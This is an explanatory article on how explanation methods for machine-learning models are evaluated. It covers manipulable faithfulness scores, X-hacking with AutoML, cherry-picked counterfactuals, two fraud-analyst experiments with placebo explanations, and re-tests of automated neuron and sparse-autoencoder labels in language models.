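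Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for favourable settings. They used options from published practice: three group sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise, and blurring) and the choice of whether to rescale, which makes 18 combinations. They looked for the combination that gave a single explainer its best score and, in a separate search, the one that most favoured a chosen explainer over the other two. They ran both searches on four collections of images.

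On chest X-rays, the second search could make any of the three explainers win. On the digits, it could make LRP or Saliency win, but Kernel SHAP got no higher than second. On pictures of clothing and on ImageNet photographs, Saliency won whichever explainer the search favoured, though the settings could make its lead look trivial. With the usual settings on ImageNet, Saliency scored 124.93 and Kernel SHAP 128.72, but after a search in Kernel SHAP's favour, the scores were 74.21 and 74.66.

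The first search produced larger changes in score, such as a fall from 25.20 to 7.86 for LRP on the digits. Part of that fall probably comes from using fewer steps. A digit image has 784 pixels, so groups of 28 take 28 steps and groups of 56 take 14. The published scores look like totals over the steps, since some for the digits exceed 50, which 28 steps could not produce if the model's output lies between 0 and 1. If they are totals, fewer steps would lower the score for any explainer. The changes in ranking are better evidence because all three explainers had the same settings in those comparisons.

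### Ranking across all the settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose Mean Resilience Rank to prevent an explainer from winning because of one lucky setting. The researcher runs the comparison under every combination of settings on an agreed list, ranks the explainers each time, and averages each explainer's ranks. With three explainers, the best in each run gets 0, the next 1/3 and the worst 2/3.

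LRP had the best average rank across the four collections, at 0.29, followed by Kernel SHAP at 0.31 and Saliency in last place at 0.41. Saliency had won on three of the four collections with the usual settings, so the remedy changed which method came first. The new result is not very secure, because LRP's lead over Kernel SHAP is tiny compared with the standard deviations of their ranks (0.14 for LRP and 0.31 for Kernel SHAP), and Kernel SHAP ranked better than LRP on the clothing pictures.

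The published ranks also contain at least one error. The three averages for any collection should add up to 1, but those for the chest X-rays add up to 0.91. LRP's average there is 0.21 with no variation, which is impossible because every rank is 0, 1/3 or 2/3. The finding that ranks vary a lot doesn't depend on this entry, but the exact order of the top two might.

Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The number of runs grows quickly with each extra setting or explainer. The ranks are relative, so adding a fourth explainer can change the scores of the first three. Someone must also decide which settings belong on the list, and the researchers concede that a bad list could make manipulation easier.

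No list of combinations can rule out a flaw that they all share, such as the strangeness of half-erased pictures. An explainer that does well under all 18 combinations has a stable rank, but a shared flaw may be the reason for it.

### Scores that measure different things

Some of the disagreement between scores is not error. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement because it means an explanation must be accurate about the model but does not specify what the explanation claims.

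Two common measures show the difference. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when the experimenter removes the highlighted features, and sufficiency is how far it falls when the experimenter keeps only those features. For example, a model might answer "cow" if it detects either horns or an udder, and a heatmap might highlight only the horns. The model still answers "cow" when given only the horns, so the heatmap scores perfectly on sufficiency. Removing the horns doesn't change the answer, because the udder is still there, so the heatmap fails on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the horns are enough for the answer but not necessary.

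Shanklin and colleagues express eight such measures in one mathematical form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses. They show that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The choice of measure can therefore favour one explanation over another, and they argue that researchers should justify it by the explanation's purpose.

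Their main example is the notice of "principal reasons" that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant, dividing the difference in risk score among the applicant's characteristics, and naming the ones with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points evenly between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. If the applicant's file showed heavy credit use by mistake, correcting that entry alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the entries named in the notice.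 But the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues find that the law and the purpose of the notice support some choices, such as a reference applicant who only just qualified, but leave others undecided. They do not conclude that splitting the points is wrong. Their findings leave developers with some freedom, but less than before. An outsider could also check a developer's reasons for choosing a setting, since "other papers use this setting" would no longer be a good enough reason.

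The same difficulty affects research on the inner workings of language models. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly performs one task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received the flowers. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers typically disable the rest of the network and see how much of the model's performance remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier works and found that no two had used the same method. When they tested published circuits with different methods, seemingly minor changes often altered the scores significantly. They conclude that such scores partly reflect the researchers' choices.

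### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Developers can also choose which model to explain. Suppose income and education rise and fall together in a set of loan records. One model may rely on income and another on education, and both may predict repayment about equally well. A good explainer will credit income in the first model and education in the second. Both explanations are faithful, so checking faithfulness would not expose a problem. But a lender who would rather say that education matters can deploy or publish the second model.

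*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) names this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The paper investigates how easy X-hacking is with AutoML, software that automatically tries many types of model and settings.

They used 23 data sets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. For each one, they trained a baseline random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They left all its settings at the software's defaults and used SHAP to find its most important feature. Then they ran an AutoML program for one hour, set to optimize only for accuracy. Among the models that beat the baseline, they counted how many did not have that feature among their three most important.

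For about a third of the data sets, no model produced in the hour both improved accuracy and displaced the feature. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model displaced it. For the rest, only some of the more accurate models did.

Analysts have the most room to choose their result in the mixed group, where they can pick either explanation and point to good accuracy in support. They have less room in the second group, where the baseline gives the unusual explanation. An honest analyst who wanted the most accurate model there would almost certainly end up with a different top feature, so the unrepresentative explanation would come from someone who stopped at the default settings. The experiment tried to displace only one feature per data set, which Sharma and colleagues chose because they had no agenda of their own. Someone with an agenda might care about a feature that is easier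 or harder to displace.

A feature can be important in several models but affect their predictions in different directions. In data on heart disease, height was one of the three most important features, which were hard to displace. Greater height lowered the predicted risk in several models that beat the baseline, but raised it or had no clear effect in the baseline and other models. An analyst could publish the plot from one model as evidence that height protects the heart, without mentioning the other models.

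Simulations by Sharma and colleagues showed why SHAP values are easier to manipulate on some data sets than on others. When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can shift credit from one to the other without losing accuracy. As the researchers added noise so that the features shared less information, shifting credit reduced accuracy more. They write that if all the features were completely independent, nobody could manipulate the SHAP values without changing the accuracy.

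The risk also seems to depend on the software. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) ran two AutoML programs, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets and examined all the models that performed nearly as well as the best one. They identified the feature that the most models ranked near the top, then measured the share of models that did not rank it there. For AutoGluon, this share was close to zero on most data sets when they counted only models that performed very close to the best. For H2O, it was much higher.

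They call this a structural difference between the programs, which may be too strong, because memory errors forced them to limit H2O to 20 models and they measured importance differently for some of those models. A result of zero also requires only that every model agree on one feature, so it is less reassuring than Woźnica and colleagues suggest when they write that it leaves no room for manipulation. Lending models might all rank income near the top and still disagree about whether the applicant's postcode matters.

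The clearest example of an innocent choice changing the result comes from cancer research. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 simple models to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models differed in which patients they were trained on and in regularisation, a penalty on large gene weights. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strong and weak penalties, but the top genes were different. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 divisions of the patients when the penalty was strong, and in none when it was weak.

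Biologists often deal with such instability by averaging over many models, so Bensmail simulated 350 analysts who each tried a range of penalties, averaged the explanations and reported the top 50 genes. The list resembled one individual model quite closely, and which model depended on where the analyst had centred the range (rank correlation 0.92). With a conventional range, HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports.

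None of these simulated analysts preferred one gene to another, but a routine technical decision they made determined which genes would be reported. The result comes from simple models and a single task, but it is also a reason for caution about Mean Resilience Rank, which averages over settings that somebody has to choose.

### How often it happens, and how anyone would know

These experiments show that favourable selection is easy, but not how often developers do it. Sharma and colleagues state that they have no evidence of X-hacking "in the wild". Wickstrøm and colleagues manipulated their own comparisons and did not claim that any published comparison had been manipulated. Studies that compare a method's first published results with later ones come closer to measuring the problem. The ease of selection still makes a single good score from a developer weak evidence, even if the developer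 never searched for it, because a reader cannot tell whether other reasonable settings would have given the same result.

Sharma and colleagues suggest two ways to detect selection. A reviewer with access to the data could run an AutoML search and plot how the explanation varies across many reasonable models. If the published explanation is an outlier, it deserves suspicion. The reviewer could also compare the developer's code with the paper's description and with normal practice in the field. To prevent selection, they recommend preregistered plans that cover the whole range of models and settings.

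The plot can make an honest analyst look suspicious, because an honest choice will sometimes land at the edge by chance. It can also miss a dishonest analyst, who can choose either of two explanations without looking unusual when good models are evenly split between them. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the reviewer's search may not represent what analysts really do.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how much cherry-picking an auditor could detect. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, such as the applicant earning €10,000 more. Usually many different changes would have reversed it, so a lender can mention income without disclosing that being male would also have been enough.

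They used a program that searches for these changes partly at random, and ran it on census data with and without a ban on changing sex, marital status and similar features. The ban imitates a provider who hides the model's reliance on those features. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations were better on average with the ban, although one might expect it to make them worse, since a good counterfactual changes few features. The random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, often affected quality more than the ban did. An auditor who checked only explanation quality would therefore have little chance of noticing the ban.

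More access helps auditors, but they can still miss manipulation. In one test, a simulated auditor had the provider's full code, seeds and stated rule for choosing the best explanation. The provider had secretly used a different rule, but the explanations for the first ten people all fitted the stated one. Among the first 100 people, eight explanations broke it. A provider could also try many seeds and disclose only the convenient ones, and rerunning the disclosed code would not reveal the others.

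Hinns and colleagues therefore expect limiting the choices beforehand to work better than catching bad ones later. They recommend that providers use seeds announced in advance, or combine results from several seeds, and state how much computing the search may use. They also want each industry to agree on the explanation methods and on the rule for choosing among the results.

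## A fraud-detection study repeated under realistic conditions

Researchers have as many choices to make when they test explanations with people as when they use faithfulness scores. Two experiments on credit card fraud show how much such choices can matter. In both, the same three professional analysts judged orders from the same large online retailer with the help of the same three explainers. The team that ran the second experiment reports a "drastically different conclusion" from the first, but the results are closer than that suggests, and it is hard to say which change to the experiment produced the remaining differences.

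The retailer's model gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. In the repeat study's data, the system automatically approved most orders below 500 and declined most above 617. Analysts reviewed those in between, where the model was least certain. Both experiments tested whether analysts make better decisions when given an explanation of the score.

### The original experiment

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiment. Six of the seven researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, but they had not invented any of the three explainers in the study, which were SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's answers on many slightly altered copies of an order. TreeInterpreter follows an order through each decision tree in the model and credits whichever input decided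 each branch. All three explanations looked alike on screen, listing the six most influential inputs in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then the score as well, and finally an explanation too. Without the middle stage, nobody could tell whether the score or the explanation had helped. Scott Lundberg, an inventor of SHAP, had left this stage out of a 2018 trial in which anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model and SHAP together than on their own, but the improvement may have been entirely due to the model.

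| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders rejected | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% (± 6) | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% (± 6) | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% (± 5) | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% (± 5) | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
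| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% (± 5) | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The margins are approximate 90% intervals, in percentage points, from the standard formula for a proportion.

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate (p = 0.08, which counted as significant under the study's lenient threshold of 0.10). Adding an explanation to the score raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points. The abstract reports this as an improvement, but the body of the paper says it was not statistically significant. The analysts were most accurate without the model's help.

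The analysts' opinions were a poor guide to their results. They rated TreeInterpreter most favourably but were least accurate with it, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Of the explainers, they rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster. Jesus and colleagues suspect this was because its explanations were too repetitive, since one input appeared in 90% of them. The explainers also gave different explanations of the same model. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of the inputs they listed.

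Jesus and colleagues' conclusions show little sign of wishful thinking, although a company that sells fraud detection might like to report that explanations work. They wrote that popular explainers had "a worse impact than desired". The repeat addressed weaknesses in the study's design.

### What the repeat changed

In work led by Carnegie Mellon University, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the fraud-detection study. They described it in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, and posted a first version of the paper in June 2022. The analysts saw only orders that were new to them.

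| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders in the test | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Main measure of a good decision | Accuracy and related error rates | Percent Dollar Regret, a measure of money lost |
| Analysts' options | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Orders per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Conditions without a real explanation | Details only; details and score | The same two, plus random explanations and irrelevant explanations |

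The fraud rate affects what accuracy means. Someone who approved every order without reading it would be right 50% of the time in the original and 85% of the time in the repeat. It can also change which condition comes first, because accuracy is

fraud rate × share of frauds caught + (1 − fraud rate) × share of legitimate orders approved.

Putting the original study's results into this formula with a fraud rate of 15% gives an accuracy of 77% with details only, 72% with the score, and between 78% and 81% with the explainers. Accuracy is now higher with the explainers than with details only, even though the analysts' decisions are the same. These figures are not predictions, because the analysts might have behaved differently if they had seen less fraud. But the original study's most striking result, that analysts were most accurate with no AI, depends on an artificial mix of fraudulent and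 legitimate orders.

The option to escalate matters because analysts who are unsure about an order can normally pass it to a senior colleague, who may research it further or contact the customer. In the original study, they had to guess. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior analyst always decided correctly but took an extra ten minutes.

After every decision, they also asked the analysts how confident they were and whether they had enough information. Jesus and colleagues had asked for opinions only when there was an explanation to rate, so they had no baseline.

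### Counting money instead of mistakes

Accuracy treats every mistake alike. A retailer would much rather reject a legitimate $20 order than ship a $2,000 laptop to a thief. Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) is the money lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what the retailer would have earned from perfect ones:

PDR = total loss from wrong decisions ÷ total of (1 + λ) × v over all legitimate orders

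Here v is the value of an order in dollars. Rejecting a legitimate order costs (β + δλ) × v, approving a fraudulent one costs α × v, and a correct decision costs nothing. Amarasinghe and colleagues used these values:

- λ = 3 is the customer's expected future worth, as a multiple of the current order.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a rejected customer abandons the purchase instead of paying another way.
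- δ = 0.1 is the chance that a rejected customer never comes back.
- α = 3 is the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of the order. It covers the refund, the lost goods, card fees and longer-term costs, such as attracting more fraud.

A legitimate $100 order is therefore worth $400 to the retailer. Rejecting it costs $80, and approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300.

The paper prints α as −3, which must be a mistake, because the formula would then count every missed fraud as a gain. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Practice*, a talk on the same experiment, Amarasinghe (2022) weights a missed fraud at minus α times the order's value, which makes sense only if α is positive.

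Suppose two analysts review the same four orders.

| Order | Analyst A | A's loss | Analyst B | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, legitimate | Approves | $0 | Approves | $0 |
| $50, legitimate | Approves | $0 | Rejects | $40 |
| $50, legitimate | Approves | $0 | Rejects | $40 |
| $200, fraudulent | Approves | $600 | Rejects | $0 |
| **Total loss** | | **$600** | | **$80** |

Analyst A is right three times out of four, for an accuracy of 75%, and analyst B is right twice, for 50%. The three legitimate orders total $200 and could have earned the retailer $800. A's PDR is 600 ÷ 800, or 75%, while B's is 80 ÷ 800, or 10%. The retailer should prefer B because B's PDR is lower, even though B is less accurate.

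Measuring PDR precisely takes more cases than measuring accuracy, because one expensive order can dominate the result. PDR also requires researchers to choose four additional values, which gives them more analytic flexibility. Amarasinghe and colleagues chose these values partly by consulting the analysts after the experiment, although fixing them beforehand would have been safer. They report that their findings held when they varied the values.

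### Results of the repeat

| What the analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
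| With random explanations | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

With 500 orders per condition, the 90% margin of error for accuracy is about 3 points. For the share of frauds caught, it is about 9 points, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Amarasinghe and colleagues show the intervals for PDR on a chart but don't print the numbers. A rough calculation from the number of missed frauds suggests a margin of at least 2 points.

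Adding the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points (p = 0.03) but did not appreciably change PDR. The analysts rejected fewer legitimate orders but missed about as many frauds as before, and missed frauds cost the most.

Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly change PDR, accuracy or the escalation rate, but it slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per order with SHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03).

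The analysts were less accurate in all seven conditions than someone who approves every order, who would be right 85% of the time. But approving everything would do worse financially, which accuracy alone doesn't show. If fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, that strategy's PDR would be about 13%, higher than the analysts' PDR in any condition.

These times include an assumed ten minutes for every escalated order. Without that penalty, the analysts took about 44 seconds per order with details only, 38 with the score and 48 with SHAP. So most of the time the score seemed to save came from fewer escalations and depends on the ten-minute assumption. Most of the delay from the explanations was time the analysts themselves spent on the order.

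Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations were useful, which is weaker than finding evidence that they were useless. With a margin of 2 points or more, the experiment could easily have missed a 1-point reduction in PDR, and 1% of potential revenue might matter to a large retailer. It could also have missed some harm, since the share of frauds the analysts caught was about 10 percentage points lower with each real explainer than with the score alone.

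The explanations did raise confidence. The analysts said "I'm sure" about 12% of their decisions with details only and 24% with the score, and real explanations raised the share by more than ten points again. Someone who evaluated these explainers by the analysts' reported confidence would have called them a success. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted inputs compared with past decisions. They also wanted the screen to use the explanations to direct them to the relevant details.

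Software can also write persuasive rationales for bad decisions. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent gathered evidence on suspicious transactions and wrote up its reasoning. When it disagreed with the original classifier, it usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper suggests that the agent could still prepare cases for human review, but leaves testing this with fraud analysts to later work.

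### Placebo explanations

The repeated fraud-detection study used random and irrelevant explanations as placebos. The random ones listed inputs picked by chance, and the irrelevant ones listed details such as the seconds on an order's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address.

These controls help prevent a careless developer from crediting SHAP with a gain that probably came from the score. Compared with analysts who saw details only, analysts with SHAP were 5.3 points more accurate, and analysts with random explanations were 6.1 points more accurate. Both of these groups also saw the score.

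The analysts were less confident with placebo explanations, which were random or irrelevant, than with real ones. They also rated their information as worse with placebos than with no explanation. So something in the content of the real explanations, not merely their presence, made the analysts more confident, but it did not measurably improve their decisions.

Bad explanations may also do harm. The analysts caught 30% of frauds with irrelevant explanations and 49% with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the error rates in these conditions as similar, but sampling error doesn't easily explain a 19-point gap. However, this is one of many comparisons, and the placebo conditions came last, when the analysts may have been tired.

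Shymanski and colleagues designed a chess experiment around placebo explanations. Online workers solved up to ten practice puzzles, in which a computer recommended a move whenever they made a mistake, and then up to five test puzzles without help. One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also got placebo explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added no information to the recommendation. A third group got useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiment did not test an explainer.

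They scored each puzzle as 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds), which rewards people for solving it quickly and with few mistakes.

| Group | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the test puzzles, people who had received useful explanations did significantly better than those who had received placebos (p = 0.02), but not significantly better than those who had received none. During practice, the placebo group had scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation, so researchers who looked only at practice scores would have concluded that empty explanations improved people's chess. To keep only serious attempts, the researchers removed puzzles that people had not finished, had spent more than five minutes on or had got wrong more than ten times, which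 left 208 of the 371 test attempts.

Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, and if anything it was highest among people who saw no explanation. This does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction failed and suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

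They count the lack of a significant difference between placebo and useful explanations as support for their prediction that people would find the two equally satisfying. But with only about 30 people per group, the survey could have missed a sizeable difference. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that the test puzzles detected a difference between useful and placebo explanations that the survey did not.

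Results from other studies differ on whether explanations make people trust an AI system more. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), every explanation format raised trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised self-reported trust, and lowered it for the most accurate model. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents programmed with beliefs and goals, found that full explanations lowered trust compared with none, perhaps because they were too long. A developer who compares a new explainer with no explanation therefore can't count on a favorable result, and wouldn't be able to interpret it if they got one.

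*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model against a placebo. Participants judged the size of another model's error, and the placebo group read an explanation from a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no written explanation, 45.8% with the placebo and 47.9% with the real one, differences well within chance. Real explanations raised confidence (p = 0.002), and the placebo may have done so too (p = 0.051). Few researchers include such a control, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), although it only requires shuffling the explanations so that each one is paired with the wrong case.

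### Better design or a different evaluator?

Neither experiment showed that explanations improved the accuracy of analysts who already had the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless present their results as a reversal of the original study. They write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to the explainers, but Jesus and colleagues state twice that the gain over the score alone was not significant. This mistake exaggerates the contrast between the papers, and it is odd because Jesus and three of his original co-authors also co-wrote the repeat.

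The repeat also reports accuracy, and the explanations added no detectable benefit by that measure, so the switch to PDR did not decide that question either. The switch did matter for the score, which appeared to help when measured by accuracy but made no clear difference when measured in money.

The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the original study but raised it by almost 6 in the repeat. Given the same kind of information, details and a score, the same analysts caught 25% of frauds the first time and 49% the second. Explanations and placebos cannot be responsible, because that condition contained neither. The formula for accuracy does not explain the reversal either, since the score still lowers accuracy when the original results are adjusted to 15% fraud. The analysts may have behaved differently because fraud was rarer or because they could escalate. They may also have improved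 with practice, or the new orders may have been easier. The experiments changed all of these together, so nobody can separate their effects.

The study also had only three analysts. The differences in decision time remained after Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed for differences between the three, but this cannot be used to predict how a fourth would behave. They point out that these were all the analysts available at the retailer, so the result may be a fair guide to that workplace. All three went through the conditions in the same order, starting with details only and ending with the placebos. Practice would normally make people faster, which makes the slowdown with explanations more believable and the speed-up with the score less believable.

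The repeat was only partly the work of outsiders. Four of its nine authors were at Feedzai and had worked on the original, and Feedzai's research site lists the paper among the company's publications. Neither team had invented the explainers, so both experiments were neutral comparisons in that respect.

The two papers are therefore much better evidence for careful design than for a change of evaluator. Feedzai's researchers could have adopted a realistic fraud rate, an option to escalate, a measure of cost and a placebo group without help. The newcomers from Carnegie Mellon may have prompted these changes, but the papers do not show whether they did. Finding out would require an insider team and an outside team to each design a test of the same explainers without seeing the other's plan.

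## Labels for the parts of language models, tested again

In research on the inner workings of language models, both outsiders and developers have re-tested the same kinds of explanation, mostly short labels describing the text that one part of a network responds to. These re-tests provide more evidence about what difference an outside evaluator makes than the fraud-detection experiments, which cannot show this.

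### How a neuron gets a label

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every neuron produces a number called its activation. If a neuron's activation is high on "Monday" and "Friday" and low elsewhere, a researcher might label it "days of the week". Finding such patterns by hand takes too long when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

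In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to automatically label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Their method had three steps.

1. GPT-4 read the excerpts on which a neuron was most active, along with the activation for each token, and wrote a short label.
2. A simulator, which was GPT-4 again, read the label and some excerpts without the activations, and guessed the activation for each token.
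3. The researchers scored the label by the correlation between the guessed and real activations, where 1 is perfect.

This is stricter than checking whether a label sounds sensible, because a sensible label for the wrong neuron would score badly. In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than humans did. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were "not very interesting". *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives the average score in layer 10 as 0.147. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

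OpenAI also stated the method's main limits. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which no short label can cover. A label describes what activates a neuron, but not what the neuron then does. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might help the model either capitalise the next word or count sentences. The labels also describe only a correlation, so even a high-scoring label could fail on unusual text.

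Another weakness is that the labels were too broad, which the paper's list of contributions credits one of the researchers with noticing. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains why such labels can still score well. If a neuron responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's guesses and measures how much the model's output changes. This score took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

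### Labels that fail away from the strongest examples

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses an imaginary neuron to show how a bad label can get a perfect score. The neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI calculated each score from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the simulator correctly predicts the neuron's activations. The random five will probably contain neither year, so the simulator correctly predicts that the neuron is inactive.

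The mistake can affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The label would therefore get a perfect score more than 99% of the time, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names. Anyone who ran the model on a sentence containing "2001" would find the mistake. Scoring a label on the strongest activations is like testing "add two" with 8, 10, 12 in Wason's experiment, because both use the cases most likely to fit.

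Huang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, looked for such mistakes in 300 real labels, chosen at random from those that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for anything that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fitted the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

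| Label | Neuron active, as expected | Neuron inactive, though the text fits | Neuron active, though the text does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | A sentence about revamping a website |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | A sentence about twisting a doorknob |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | A sentence about a software engineer |

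On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the text that fitted its label. Of the text that activated the neuron, only 50% fitted the label. When the researchers paired labels with neurons at random, the combined score was zero, so the original labels did contain information about their neurons.

Some of the failures suggest what the neurons were responding to. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and it failed to respond to days that did not follow "on". Another, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on opposites such as "significant" and "enormous".

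The 50% figure may slightly understate how well the labels work, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had written the labels to describe the strongest activations. But the same low threshold inflates the 64% figure, since even a faint response counted as a success.

GPT-4 had scored all 300 of these labels between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, the score had almost no relation to accuracy on the new test (a correlation of −0.1), so a higher score was no extra reason to trust a label. The score may still help separate good labels from terrible ones, since this comparison included no low-scoring labels.

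Huang and colleagues also tested whether labelled neurons affect the output as their labels imply. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer "2024". The experimenter then replaces a labelled neuron's activation with its activation for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer "2001".

The researchers swapped activations in groups of neurons with labels about common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and places. For most tasks, the neurons with the highest-scoring labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random, though number neurons did better. In every task, the researchers got much better results by choosing neurons whose activations were highest on the relevant words and low on others, so influential neurons did exist, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

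OpenAI had already said its labels did not cover effects on the output, so this result does not contradict its claims. The result matters to people who might use the labels to decide which neurons to edit. Huang and colleagues were independent of OpenAI, but several of them had helped develop the kind of intervention method their paper recommends. The test was possible because OpenAI had released its labels and scores, including the bad ones.

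### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. A common theory is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these concepts. It converts the activations at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Only a few latents may be active at once, perhaps 32 out of tens of thousands, which encourages each one to stand for a single concept. But training rewards only accurate rebuilding with few latents, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The latents need not mean anything to a person, so researchers label them afterwards, usually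 by a method like OpenAI's.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these labels using the idea behind the randomisation tests for heatmaps. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

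To score a label, the researchers gave it to a language model with excerpts in which some tokens were highlighted. The model had to predict whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activated the latent. Scores run from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). In the largest model the researchers tested, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Several other standard measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, also failed to separate trained from random models clearly.

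A random network can have accurate labels because it still converts the same word into the same numbers each time. A latent can therefore respond to "Tuesday", and the label "the word Tuesday" will be correct, but that label describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. The control removes this consistency by giving a word different noise each time it appears.

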